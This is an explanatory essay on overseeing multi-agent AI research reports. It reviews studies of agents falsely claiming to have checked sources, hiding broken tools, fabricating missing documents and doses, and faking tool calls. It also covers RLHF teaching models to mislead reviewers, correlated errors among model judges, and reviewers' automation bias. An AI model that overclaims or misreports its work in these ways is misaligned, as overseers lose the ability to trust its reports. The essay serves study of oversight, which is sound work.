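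These results are mixed for an overseer. With sub-agents, 69% of the reviews that admitted no gap had touched every file, compared with 48% without them. But admissions of a gap almost disappeared with sub-agents, and they were the only warning an overseer could act on without opening the trace.

The experiment does not show which agent was responsible for the false claims, because Smyth and colleagues pool everything the agents read. An agent working alone has a record in its context of what it opened, but an orchestrator usually has no such record for its sub-agents. If a sub-agent opens five of its 20 proofs and reports that it has checked them all, the orchestrator may repeat the claim with nothing in its context to show that it is false. The overseer would receive the same false claim if the orchestrator had made it up.

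Anthropic has some evidence that orchestrators do pass on such claims. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which reports the company's tests of that model, includes another model's review of a near-final draft. The reviewer, Claude Mythos 5, had access to internal records and noted that the draft did not discuss how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other agents, although internal reports and preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". The quoted statement does not specify how often this happens. Anthropic called the review "broadly reasonable" and plans to analyse multi-agent settings in future.

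### Hidden obstacles and unfinished searches

The agents in OverclaimBench could have finished their tasks. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined what agents report when they cannot do the task. They gave 11 models 200 tasks with broken tools, irrelevant files or documents that did not exist. They define "upward deception" as a final report that makes the task look successful when the trace shows that it failed. They assume the user sees only the report.

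When the tool for reading a file was broken, the agents gave an answer without disclosing the problem in 62.5% of cases on average. When the requested file was unreadable but a similarly named one was available, they silently used the other file in 53.6% of cases. When asked to download and analyse a document that did not exist, they wrote a fake version in 45.0% of cases, with no hint that it was invented. In one run, the agent's log recorded "Dose found: None" for the blood thinner Xarelto, and the agent then supplied a specific dose.

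Requiring a fixed answer format made this worse. When Guo and colleagues removed the requirement for three of the more deceptive models, the rate of undisclosed failure fell from between 87.5% and 95% to between 47.5% and 72.5%. Orchestrators routinely prescribe a format in their briefs, and a sub-agent told to return an effect size in months may have nowhere to write that it could not open the study. Telling the same three models not to guess and to report anything unusual also helped, but they still hid the problem in 25% to 50% of cases.

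An agent can also stop early without meeting any obstacle. In *When Is Enough Not Enough?*, Ko, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave search agents 215 questions whose answers had to satisfy at least three separate conditions. At every step, an evaluating model recorded whether the search results supported each condition and whether the agent believed the condition was satisfied. They called an answer "underverified" if the agent finished while the evidence for at least one condition was missing or negative.

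The most accurate agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, answered 56.7% of the questions correctly, and 52.1% of its answers were underverified. About a third of its correct answers were underverified, so an overseer who confirmed that an answer was right would learn little about whether the agent had checked it. Ko and colleagues found four patterns behind the underverified answers: the agent asserted without evidence that a condition was satisfied, overlooked evidence against a condition, repeated searches that found nothing new, or stopped without considering a condition at all.

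Tongyi DeepResearch stopped without considering a condition less often than a smaller agent with no special training for search (33% against 55%), but it more often asserted one without evidence (20% against 7%). Unsupported assertions are worse for someone who reads only the report, because that reader can at least notice when a condition is missing.

An agent's statement that it has searched enough is not much use either. In *CAVEAT* (2026), a test of shopping agents, the agents often made such statements whether or not they had found the best product. On the hardest tasks, all 50 of GPT-5.6 Sol's failed runs ended on the first of 88 pages, where it bought an acceptable but inferior product.

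### Why agents overclaim

Smyth and colleagues offer two explanations, both about how developers reward models during training. One is that training rewards apparent success. If a grader cannot tell a complete review from a report that falsely claims one, both earn the same reward, and a report that admits a gap may earn less. On a long task, claiming to have done the work takes much less effort than doing it, so training would favour the claim.

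The other explanation is that the model learned the wrong goal even though the rewards were always correct. Suppose the training tasks were short enough that the model always did the work it reported. A model that aimed to do the work and one that aimed to report completion would have behaved identically, so training could not have favoured either. Their behaviour would differ only later, on tasks long enough that the work took substantial effort.

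The most direct evidence for the first explanation comes from OpenAI. Smyth and colleagues note that the company attributed false claims by its older o3 model to graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. They also point to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Some of the agents expected a scorer to read their traces, and at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. This fits a model that has learned to satisfy whoever scores it, although the circumstances were unusual.

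OpenAI tried to correct the problem by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure, but the results are harder to interpret. Guo and colleagues found that GPT-5, which had received training against deception, always disclosed when the document did not exist, but did not disclose that the download tool was missing in 72.5% of the tasks where the document existed and the tool was unavailable. The later GPT-5.6 models misled the reader in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews on OverclaimBench. The training seems not to have made the models much more honest outside the situations it covered. The models may have learned too narrow a lesson, or other training tasks may have continued to reward apparent success.

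Anthropic's review of about one and a half million training episodes counts against the second explanation, at least for Claude Opus 5. In some episodes, mostly in mathematics, the model's answer described reasoning or checks that its private reasoning did not contain. In one, it guessed the answer to a cube-folding puzzle because the problem looked familiar, then presented the guess as the result of an analysis. So the model's claims did sometimes differ from its work during training. These episodes support the first explanation only if such answers earned at least as much reward as honest ones.

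Agents may sometimes overclaim simply because they lose track of what they have checked. Ko and colleagues tested this by giving agents a running record of which conditions the evidence supported. For an agent built on gpt-oss-120b, the share of underverified answers fell from 76.3% to 49.8% without retraining. For Tongyi DeepResearch, the share barely fell, from 52.1% to 51.4%, so poor record-keeping cannot be the whole explanation.

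Developers could distinguish between the two training explanations by checking their own records. If rewards for apparent success are the cause, the records should contain reports that claimed more work than the agent did, and these should have scored at least as well as reports that admitted a gap. If the model learned the wrong goal from accurate rewards, such reports should be almost absent.

A developer could test this more conclusively by training one copy of a model only on tasks short enough for it always to finish, and another on long tasks with a grader given only the final report, and then assigning both copies long reviews. If the first copy overclaims as often as the second, a wrongly learned goal is enough to explain the behaviour, and training needs to include longer tasks. If only the second copy overclaims, the grader is at fault and would need to compare the report with the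 trace.

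## Why sound sub-reports can add up to a wrong conclusion

Suppose every sub-agent at the ministry did the work it reported and read its sources correctly, and the orchestrator merged the sub-reports without distorting them. The official could check each sub-report against its sources, find no fault, and still send the minister a wrong recommendation. The sub-reports may all share one error, the orchestrator may never have assigned an important question, or the problem may appear only when the sub-reports are combined.

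### Twelve reports and one data set

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose all twelve sub-reports address whether the tutoring programme works, each using different studies. The official starts out thinking the programme is as likely to work as not. A sub-report is favourable with probability 0.9 if the programme works and 0.3 if it doesn't, so each favourable one triples the odds that it works. If the sub-reports are independent, twelve favourable ones raise those odds to 3^12, or 531,441 to 1.

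Now suppose the studies all take their test scores from one national data set, which has a 10% chance of being flawed. For example, tutored pupils may have sat the test a month later than the others and so appear to have learned more. If the data are flawed, each sub-report has a 90% chance of being favourable, whether or not tutoring works.

If the programme works, the flaw makes no difference, and the probability of twelve favourable sub-reports is about 28% (0.9^12). If the programme doesn't work, there are two ways to get them. Either the data are sound and all twelve sub-reports happen to be wrong, which has a probability of about one in two million, or the data are flawed, which has a probability of about 2.8% (0.1 × 0.9^12) when combined with twelve favourable sub-reports. Dividing 28% by 2.8% gives odds of about 10 to 1.

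| Favourable sub-reports | Odds if independent | Odds with a 10% chance of flawed data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 9 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| 4 | 81 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| 12 | 531,441 to 1 | 10 to 1 |

The last eight sub-reports barely change the odds, and a thousand more from the same data would leave them at 10 to 1. A check of the data set that reduced the chance of a flaw to 1% would raise the odds to about 100 to 1. The official also needs to know how many sub-reports depend on the data. If only six depended on it and the other six were independent, the odds would be about 7,200 to 1.

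Perfect agreement can even count against a conclusion. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) analysed a similar hidden failure in police line-ups. Based on experimental results, they assumed that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. They also assumed that witnesses in a biased line-up pick the suspect 90% of the time, regardless of guilt. If 1% of line-ups are biased and the suspect is initially as likely to be guilty as innocent, no number of unanimous witnesses can make guilt 95% certain. Beyond a certain number, each extra identification makes guilt less likely, because unanimity is more likely in a biased line-up than in a fair one with a guilty suspect. The ministry's odds level off instead of falling, because flawed data and a working programme produce favourable sub-reports at the same rate.

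Readers often give repeated evidence too much weight. In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) had people read four articles predicting that Japan's economy would improve and one predicting that it wouldn't. When all four optimistic articles cited the same expert, readers were only 2 points less confident on a 100-point scale than when each cited a different one, a difference that chance could explain. Most had noticed which experts the articles cited. In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues (2025) showed people up to ten supporting posts and found that readers do eventually distinguish the two cases, with confidence continuing to rise when new experts agreed but levelling off when the same expert reappeared. The official has a harder task than these readers, because the ministry's report may cite twelve different studies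 without ever naming the data set they all use.

### Mistakes that models share

Sub-agents that run on the same model may make the same mistakes even when their data differ. Researchers have measured this mostly by asking several models the same question. They often use a formula for the effective number of independent judges, in which n judges whose errors have an average correlation of r provide about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones.

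In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, which makes the nine models worth 2.18 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. That rate would have been about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

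Using models from different companies may not do much to prevent shared errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.41 independent judges. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, had found stronger correlations among models from the same developer, but the developer made little difference among the strongest models that Hossain and colleagues tested. Strong models' errors were much less correlated with those of weak models (0.07), but a mixed panel of eleven was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than the three strong models alone (93.3%).

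Using one model for every sub-report is probably worse than using several. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models made rough numerical estimates. Their errors had a correlation of 0.591 between estimates from different models and 0.906 between estimates from the same model. By the formula, 30 estimates are worth 1.65 independent ones if they come from different models and 1.1 if they come from the same model.

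These figures don't apply directly to the ministry's twelve sub-reports, which draw on different sources and may answer different questions. They are more relevant when several agents check the same claim, as in newer research tools with a verification step. If three agents approve a sentence, the official has much less evidence that it is correct than three independent approvals would provide.

### The argument of Bowkis and colleagues

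*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, considers a case with much higher stakes. It examines a plan to have AI agents do a growing share of the research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Each generation of agents would help study the next. Their work would feed into an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the probability that the next generation is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). The paper argues that this assessment could be badly wrong even if the agents doing the research are not scheming.

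They distinguish failures in single outputs from failures of aggregation. A single output fails when a piece of research is wrong and reviewers don't notice. This is likely on tasks without clear criteria where human judgement is consistently flawed, because training on human approval concentrates an agent's mistakes among those that people miss. Aggregation fails when each piece of research is correct up to its stated uncertainty, but whoever combines the pieces misjudges how those uncertainties are related. For example, ten papers might each provide evidence that the next agent is safe while relying on the same theory of how models behave. A reader who treats them as independent will underestimate the risk, because an error in the theory would undermine all ten.

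Bowkis and colleagues identify three sources of correlation:

- The agents share weights, training data and a training process, so a bias in the reward they were trained on can affect all of them.
- The human reviewers share biases.
- The research itself shares assumptions, methods and concepts.

Some of these links are easy to see, such as when two papers use the same technique, but others are unknown. Links can also exist among a group of papers when no two are correlated. Suppose separate coin tosses decide whether each of two sub-reports is favourable, and a third is favourable exactly when the first two agree. Any two are independent, yet together they determine the third. The formula for judges would give a count of three independent reports, because it uses only correlations between pairs.

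The problem gets worse as the body of evidence grows. Bowkis and colleagues argue that having an agent select a few key papers as the basis for the assessment replaces the difficulty of combining many papers with trust in the agent's judgement of which papers matter. At the ministry, the official has time to read six of the twelve sub-reports and might ask the orchestrator for the six most important. If those six were sound, that would show only that the orchestrator can pick out six sound sub-reports. The official would still have to trust it about the other six, one of which may be the only one to mention that tutored pupils sat the test later.

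The case above rests on argument rather than experiment. Bowkis and colleagues do not estimate how often aggregation fails, but they suggest testing how well agents predict sets of correlated events. The error rates they cite concern single outputs. OpenAI, for example, found that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples.

### Questions no sub-report was asked

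The trials behind the mathematics sub-report used qualified teachers as tutors. According to the staffing sub-report, the country can recruit enough tutors for an extension, most of them university students. Both sub-reports are right, but no brief covered how much pupils learn from student tutors. Checking either sub-report against its sources would not reveal this gap, because each fully answers its own brief.

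Bowkis and colleagues mention this problem only in passing. They list judging whether a body of research is broad enough as one of the tasks that people supervise badly. Readers discussed the problem further in the comments on *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a summary of the paper on the forum LessWrong. One compared the plan to the Gaussian copula, a mathematical model used before 2008 to price bundles of loans. Analysts had estimated the correlations from a period when house prices only rose, so each calculation was sound in itself but the overall position was disastrous. The commenter doubts that better aggregation would have helped, because nobody doing the work had a reason to question the framing that determined what counted as evidence.

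Another commenter, who works on verifying physical systems such as robots, was more hopeful. In that field, engineers list the situations that matter and measure which ones their tests have covered. For the ministry, a table of tutor types against outcomes would have an empty cell for progress with student tutors, and the official could spot it in seconds. But somebody would first have to think of listing tutor types. The commenter accepts that the search for missing categories never ends and that the method doesn't address correlated evidence.

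Some properties belong only to the whole, so a check applied to each part alone can pass a whole that it would have rejected.

### Belief networks and other remedies

The simplest remedy is to trust AI research less. Another commenter on the LessWrong summary expects readers to do this anyway, because they will know that some of the work is bad without knowing which, and so will change their minds less than the volume of research would seem to justify. On this view, the main harm is wasted effort rather than false confidence.

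But discounting every sub-report equally is a poor substitute for knowing what they share. Suppose the official decides that a favourable sub-report only doubles the odds. Twelve of them still give odds of 4,096 to 1. To get 10 to 1, the official would have to multiply the odds by only about 1.2 for each sub-report. That multiplier would be too low if the studies used separate data, and too high if there were 50 sub-reports instead of twelve.

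Bowkis and colleagues point to a more precise tool, Bayesian belief networks, which researchers have proposed for safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use). A network has a node with a table of probabilities for each uncertain claim, and an arrow wherever one claim affects the probability of another. The tutoring calculation is a small network with one node for whether the programme works, one for whether the data are flawed, and arrows from both to each of the twelve sub-reports.

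A network does the arithmetic correctly, but only for the links that somebody has drawn. If nobody knows that the studies share a data set, the network has no node for that data set and gives odds of 531,441 to 1. Even with the node, the result depends heavily on somebody's guess at the chance of a flaw. A 20% chance gives 5 to 1, and a 1% chance gives 100 to 1. The tables also grow quickly. If five flaws could each affect all twelve sub-reports, every sub-report would need 64 probabilities, one for each combination of the five flaws and whether the programme works. That makes 768 in all, far more than an official could estimate in three hours. A network with only the two or three most worrying links is more realistic, and drawing it would at least prompt the official to ask where the test scores came from.

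Software could help find the assumptions and data sets that several lines of research share. One LessWrong commenter has been building an interface that displays them and flags everything built on a faulty data set. The commenter has not yet found a version worth using in their own work.

Where correct answers exist, researchers can estimate the correlations instead of guessing them, but the gains have been small. Kohli tested methods that weight models by their estimated reliability. The best stable method closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would have achieved. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4% of the questions had a correct answer from at least one of 15 models, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer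 87% of the time on average. Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring shared errors on a small set of trusted examples, but the ministry would need past reports on similar questions and would have to know whether those reports' conclusions were right.

Bowkis and colleagues also propose "compactification" as a topic for future research. An agent would periodically write a few new research outputs that capture the findings of a large body of work. Developers would score these outputs by how well a separate agent, given nothing else, could predict the conclusions of the originals. They could also train agents to improve that score. People would have less to check and fewer correlations to consider. If the ministry's twelve sub-reports became three of the same length, the official could read them in one hour instead of four.

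The score measures how faithful a compactification is to the original research, not whether that research is correct. If the shared data set is flawed, the highest-scoring compactification would still let a reader predict all twelve favourable conclusions, and so would repeat the error. Raising a question that the original research did not address would not raise the score. The separate agent may also recognise the studies from its training and predict their conclusions from hints that the official would not understand. Compactification would help most if the new outputs stated their shared assumptions, because a person is more likely to notice a common data set when reading three reports than when reading twelve. But stating them would improve the score only if it helped the agent predict the original conclusions.

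### Correction by trial and error

Human research has all these faults too. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a substance that most nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light, despite a lack of evidence. Physics still made enormous progress because later experiments exposed the mistake. Someone could argue that AI research needs no special remedy because further work will correct its errors too. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) gives a related reason for optimism. Much empirical alignment research looks to Carlsmith like normal science, which people have a fairly good record of evaluating, though he thinks some other alignment research may be especially hard to evaluate.

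Bowkis and colleagues accept that iteration often works, but say that it works better in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, than in psychology. They argue that alignment lacks safe ways to learn from mistakes. An overly optimistic assessment could lead developers to release a dangerous system before anyone discovers the error. This reply is strongest if the first serious mistake is irreversible. If misaligned systems cause smaller accidents first, developers could learn from those, provided they recognise the cause.

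Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI research to be more correlated than human research. Kohli's results offer some support. He estimates that human panels are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, about twice the figure for the models. But he defined the correct answer as the majority view of 100 people, so a mistake that most people share counted as correct. He also simulated the human panels by drawing ten answers at random for each question, which hides any tendency of particular people to err together. For both reasons, the true difference could be smaller.

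One way to avoid the problem is to give agents only work that a test can score. Chen, Wen and Kirchner take this approach in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, citing Bowkis and colleagues as a reason. Their agents developed training methods to reduce ten known faults in small models, such as deception and flattery. For all ten, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had not seen. Another version of the work, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), warns that the results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. The experiment shows that agents can do useful alignment research when a benchmark measures the outcome, but it does not test the argument about combining evidence.

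The ministry cannot use a benchmark to check today whether its report is right, but a mistake about tutoring is easier to reverse than the release of a dangerous AI system. The ministry could extend the programme to a few regions first, use the student tutors it would actually hire, and test all pupils on the same day. This would delay the full decision by a year or more, but the evidence would not depend on the old data set and would answer the question that no sub-agent was asked.

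## What human reviewers catch and miss

An official who opened the right file could catch most of the errors described so far. The trace would show that a sub-agent never opened a study, and the tutoring evaluation would show that its pupils were in secondary school. OpenAI's research product already gives users an activity history, but such records help only if people notice errors when looking at them.

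*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do. Its three studies had twelve participants each, all employees of a large technology company who had used AI agents before. The agent was Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system that operates a web browser and displays its plan, its actions and screenshots of the pages it visits. It worked alone on short questions, so its traces were far shorter than those the ministry's twelve sub-agents would produce.

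### Small errors in long traces

In the first study, participants supervised three tasks at once and could step in at any time. The agent had to put a pizza in an online shopping cart, list every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, and calculate how much a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, 16 of 31 ended with a wrong result despite human supervision. The pizza order went wrong in one of nine attempts, the recipe list in five of ten, and the aquarium calculation in ten of twelve.

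The aquarium errors were small and easy to overlook. In six attempts, the agent could not find the child's ticket price and estimated one. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of the three reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, where residents pay a different price. Only two people noticed this assumption, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching.

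Participants found the traces wordy and repetitive, and several read them only when the final answer seemed odd. An estimated ticket price looked as plausible as a real one, so they had no reason to check the trace. Others saw a warning sign and carried on. One said "I'm just gonna trust it" after noticing that the agent was not on the aquarium's official website.

### Three ways to summarise a trace

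If long traces are the problem, a good summary might solve it. For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues prepared three kinds of summary by hand. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. The citation summary briefly explained the answer, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. The specification listed the requirements for a correct answer, ticked those the agent had met, and then listed the assumptions the agent had made. Participants, who could still open the full trace, judged whether each answer was right, wrong or impossible to confirm.

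| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 6 min 31 s |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 6 min 30 s |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 8 min 45 s |

Reviewers did best with the specification, but it also took them more than two minutes longer. Its lead over the flowchart on wrong answers is only six reviews, and each summary came with its own set of three questions. Easier questions alone could explain the specification's lead.

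Participants' comments suggest one reason the specification might help. They praised its list of assumptions because it showed where the agent had picked one option among several. One participant ranked the specification first because it showed what the agent had been unable to find, while the other two summaries conveyed confidence "when there really wasn't any". A specification for the tutoring report might list "cost counts every pupil enrolled" next to "progress counts only pupils who completed the course". An official who saw both lines together would have a good chance of catching the false figure of €200 per month of progress. But a person wrote the summaries in this study, and an orchestrator that had not noticed the two definitions could not list them.

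### A faster interface that caught no more errors

For the third study, the researchers combined the best elements in one interface. It linked each requirement and assumption to highlighted lines and screenshots in the trace. A coloured mark showed whether the agent had met the requirement, contradicted it or left it open. Twelve new participants each reviewed eight answers, four with the original display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely.

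| Measure | Original | New | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken to identify a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Correct verdicts on all answers | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when approving a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Hedges' g is an effect size, which puts differences in seconds, percentages and ratings on one scale. It divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual results vary, and then shrinks the result slightly because small samples tend to exaggerate it. Confidence in wrongly approved answers was 1.18 points higher with the new interface, and the standard deviation was about 1.34 points, which gives 0.88 before the correction and about 0.85 after it. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

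With the new interface, people identified wrong answers about 41 seconds faster, but they felt surer of their verdict when they missed an error. Their accuracy barely changed, with 37 of 48 verdicts correct instead of 35. The published averages imply that participants approved 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so they caught no more errors with the new one. The two extra correct verdicts came from right answers that people no longer rejected.

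Twelve participants are too few to settle any of these comparisons. The interval beside each effect gives the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. For time, that range includes zero, so the new interface may not save time. For accuracy, it runs from a moderate loss to a large gain. The interval for confidence only just excludes zero, and it is one of nine that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues calculated. If the interface had no effect and the nine results were independent, there would be about a 37% chance that at least one interval excluded zero. The interval calculation also treats several reviews by one person as if they came from different people, which makes the interval too narrow. The rise in false confidence is therefore worth following up but not yet established.

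Participants with the full trace, web access and an interface designed for the purpose still approved 11 of the 24 wrong answers. This count does not depend on comparing the two displays. However, the participants had only five minutes and all came from a single company.

The coloured marks may have contributed to the false confidence. The researchers based them on the agent's claims in the trace, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met received a green tick. One participant said the system "just seems like it's 100% confident".

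### Why a sensible process misleads

In the second study, half the participants justified approving a wrong answer by saying the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did."

A sensible plan is weak evidence that a report is correct, because incorrect reports usually have one too. For the aquarium, the right plan is to find both prices, multiply the daily price by four visits and subtract. An agent that invents one of the prices follows the same plan. Suppose that 95% of correct reports and 90% of incorrect ones come from a sensible plan. Seeing a sensible plan then multiplies the odds that the report is correct by only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. Reading the plan is still worthwhile, because seeing a bad one would halve the odds (0.05/0.10), and some participants caught errors by noticing a missing step.

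People also tend to check what is easy to check. In the third study, nine of the twelve participants verified calculations, and several compared the text with the screenshots, but they missed errors elsewhere. The official might confirm that €400 divided by two is €200 and feel reassured, although the mistake is in which pupils each figure covers.

Missing research is even harder to notice. All twelve participants felt on at least one task that the agent had not searched thoroughly enough, but they had no good way to check. One said, "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong."

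### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it enough. Psychologists studied it in cockpits and hospitals long before language models existed. They distinguish errors of commission (following wrong advice) from errors of omission (failing to act because the machine gave no alert). An official commits the first kind by repeating the false claim about primary pupils, and the second by never asking about dropouts because the report does not mention them.

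An early review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, *Automation bias* (2012), covered 74 studies with a focus on health care. They pooled results on software that advises clinicians and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. Those clinicians could form their own opinion from the patient's details, but the ministry's official has no such opinion to check the report against.

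Relying on a machine is a bias when people trust it more than its record justifies, or for the wrong reasons. If a system's last 50 reports proved accurate, it makes sense to check the next one less. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) collects evidence of such wrong reasons from studies of generative AI. Users took a fluent style or the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. Experienced software developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. People who had to approve one request after another stopped paying close attention, which the paper calls "approval fatigue". Seeing the machine's decision before forming their own also made people more likely to agree with it.

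The paper also argues that overseers who delegate research get less practice at it, so they become worse at noticing bad research. This is a position paper, not an experiment, and some of its evidence about agents comes from developers' own accounts of their work. Mitchell and colleagues trace the idea to Bainbridge, who wrote in 1983 that the more a system can do, the less prepared its operator is to take over. An official who has read only assembled reports for two years may forget what a weak evaluation looks like.

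Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings, can make its mistakes harder for people to catch. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to judge a model's work, which was either an answer to a question about a long text or a short computer program. After training, the models were no better at the tasks, but the share of incorrect work that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs. Nobody had asked the models to mislead anyone, but the training rewarded work that people approved of, so the models learned to sound right.

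Those were small models from before 2025, but OpenAI has since blamed a similar incentive for some of its o3 model's false claims. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a loop between the two effects, in which tired overseers approve bad work, developers train on those approvals, and the next model produces bad work that is harder to reject. Each link is plausible, but the paper does not measure the loop as a whole.

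### Published reports with invented sources

Laboratory studies use short tasks and volunteers. Outside the laboratory, several consulting firms and governments have had to correct or withdraw long documents published under their names since 2025 because the documents cited sources that do not exist.

*Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes two of these, both from the consulting firm Deloitte. The Australian government paid about US$290,000 for a 237-page report on its welfare system. The report cited academic papers that do not exist and included a made-up quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte repaid part of the fee, and iAfrica quotes an email in which the firm told the Australian finance department that generative AI tools had produced errors in footnotes and references. The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador paid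 nearly 1.6 million Canadian dollars for a 526-page plan to address a shortage of nurses and doctors. According to a local newspaper, the *Independent*, some of the plan's cost-effectiveness conclusions were based on invented papers. Deloitte Canada replied that it had used AI only "to support a small number of research citations" and that the corrections did not affect the findings.

South Africa's cabinet approved a draft national AI policy on 25 March 2026. A month later, the communications minister withdrew it and confirmed that its reference list contained "various fictitious sources" (SAnews, *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy*, 2026).

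Three further cases come from GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations*, a series of investigations into reports by the consulting firms EY, KPMG and PwC. GPTZero sells software that detects AI-written text and false citations, so it profits from finding them. According to Engadget's *A report on the benefits of AI was reportedly full of AI*, the *Financial Times* verified GPTZero's findings on KPMG. The *Financial Times* also verified the findings on PwC, in an article that *The Irish Times* republished.

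| Document | Who counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa's draft AI policy | Article One, a civil rights group | At least 6 of 67 sources invented |
| EY Canada, on fraud in loyalty schemes | GPTZero | 16 of 27 sources invented, misattributed or behind broken links |
| KPMG, on AI agents in customer service | GPTZero | 5 of 45 citations accurate, 28 altered, 12 too vague to trace |
| PwC Middle East, four reports | GPTZero | 4 citations invented |
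| EU cybersecurity agency, on threats | University researchers in Germany | 26 of 492 footnotes wrong |

These counts use different definitions, so they can't be used to rank the publishers. A report with few invented sources can also still make claims that its sources don't support. GPTZero found only four clearly invented citations in PwC's reports, but it found many real sources that did not support the sentences citing them. One report put the number of public charging points for electric cars in China at 13 million. The source it cited gives 3.58 million, and 13 million appears in later data from the same publisher as the number of electric cars sold. GPTZero matched 33 citations in KPMG's report to a likely source. According to its table, 14 of those sources do not support the claim, so a reviewer who confirmed only that each source existed would have passed all 14.

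Some errors were visible without opening any source. GPTZero points out that the executive summary of EY's report values all loyalty points worldwide at $200 billion and puts the unused share at 30% to 50%. Page 10 gives $200 billion as the value of the unused points alone, which would make the total at least $400 billion. The report was published with this contradiction under the names of two partners and a senior manager.

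Very little is public about what these reviewers did, so we cannot conclude that they looked and saw nothing. Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026) reports that South Africa's cabinet approved the draft. The minister inferred that somebody had included AI-generated citations without proper verification, calling this "the most plausible explanation". KPMG took its report down and said that it expects staff to follow its guidelines, "including human oversight to validate content" (*KPMG pulls report on AI usage due to apparent hallucinations* (2026)). PwC said that it has quality control processes, but did not explain how the errors got past them. EY said that it was reviewing the circumstances, according to The Indian Express. GPTZero infers from the density of errors that PwC did not fully vet its reports. It may be right, but reviewers who concentrated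 on the argument, the wording or the firm's legal exposure could also have missed the same errors.

These cases also don't show how often review works, because nobody writes an article when a reviewer deletes an invented source before publication. Invented sources are also the easiest errors to prove, since a search of the journal shows that the paper doesn't exist there. A search like that wouldn't reveal a wrong use of "primary" in a claim, so other published reports may contain similar errors that nobody has found.

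### When reviewers do catch errors

People did eventually find all of these errors. Gail Tomblin Murphy, a nursing researcher in Canada, could say at once that a paper listed under her name in Deloitte's report "does not exist", and that she had worked with only three of her six supposed co-authors. A researcher flagged the Australian report, and journalists at News24 flagged the South African one. Defenders of human review can fairly argue that it failed in these cases because reviewers lacked time, knowledge or sources, and that the remedy is to provide them.

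Researchers who study oversight largely agree about what reviewers need. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues) summarises a 2025 seminar of specialists in computing, psychology, philosophy and law. According to an account of effective oversight presented there, an overseer needs enough power over the system and its effects, access to the relevant facts, and suitable intentions for the role. Participants also stressed the need for time, training and resources. The ministry's official can reject the report and presumably wants to get it right, but can access very few of the facts in three hours. The seminar offered a framework but did not measure how much each condition helps.

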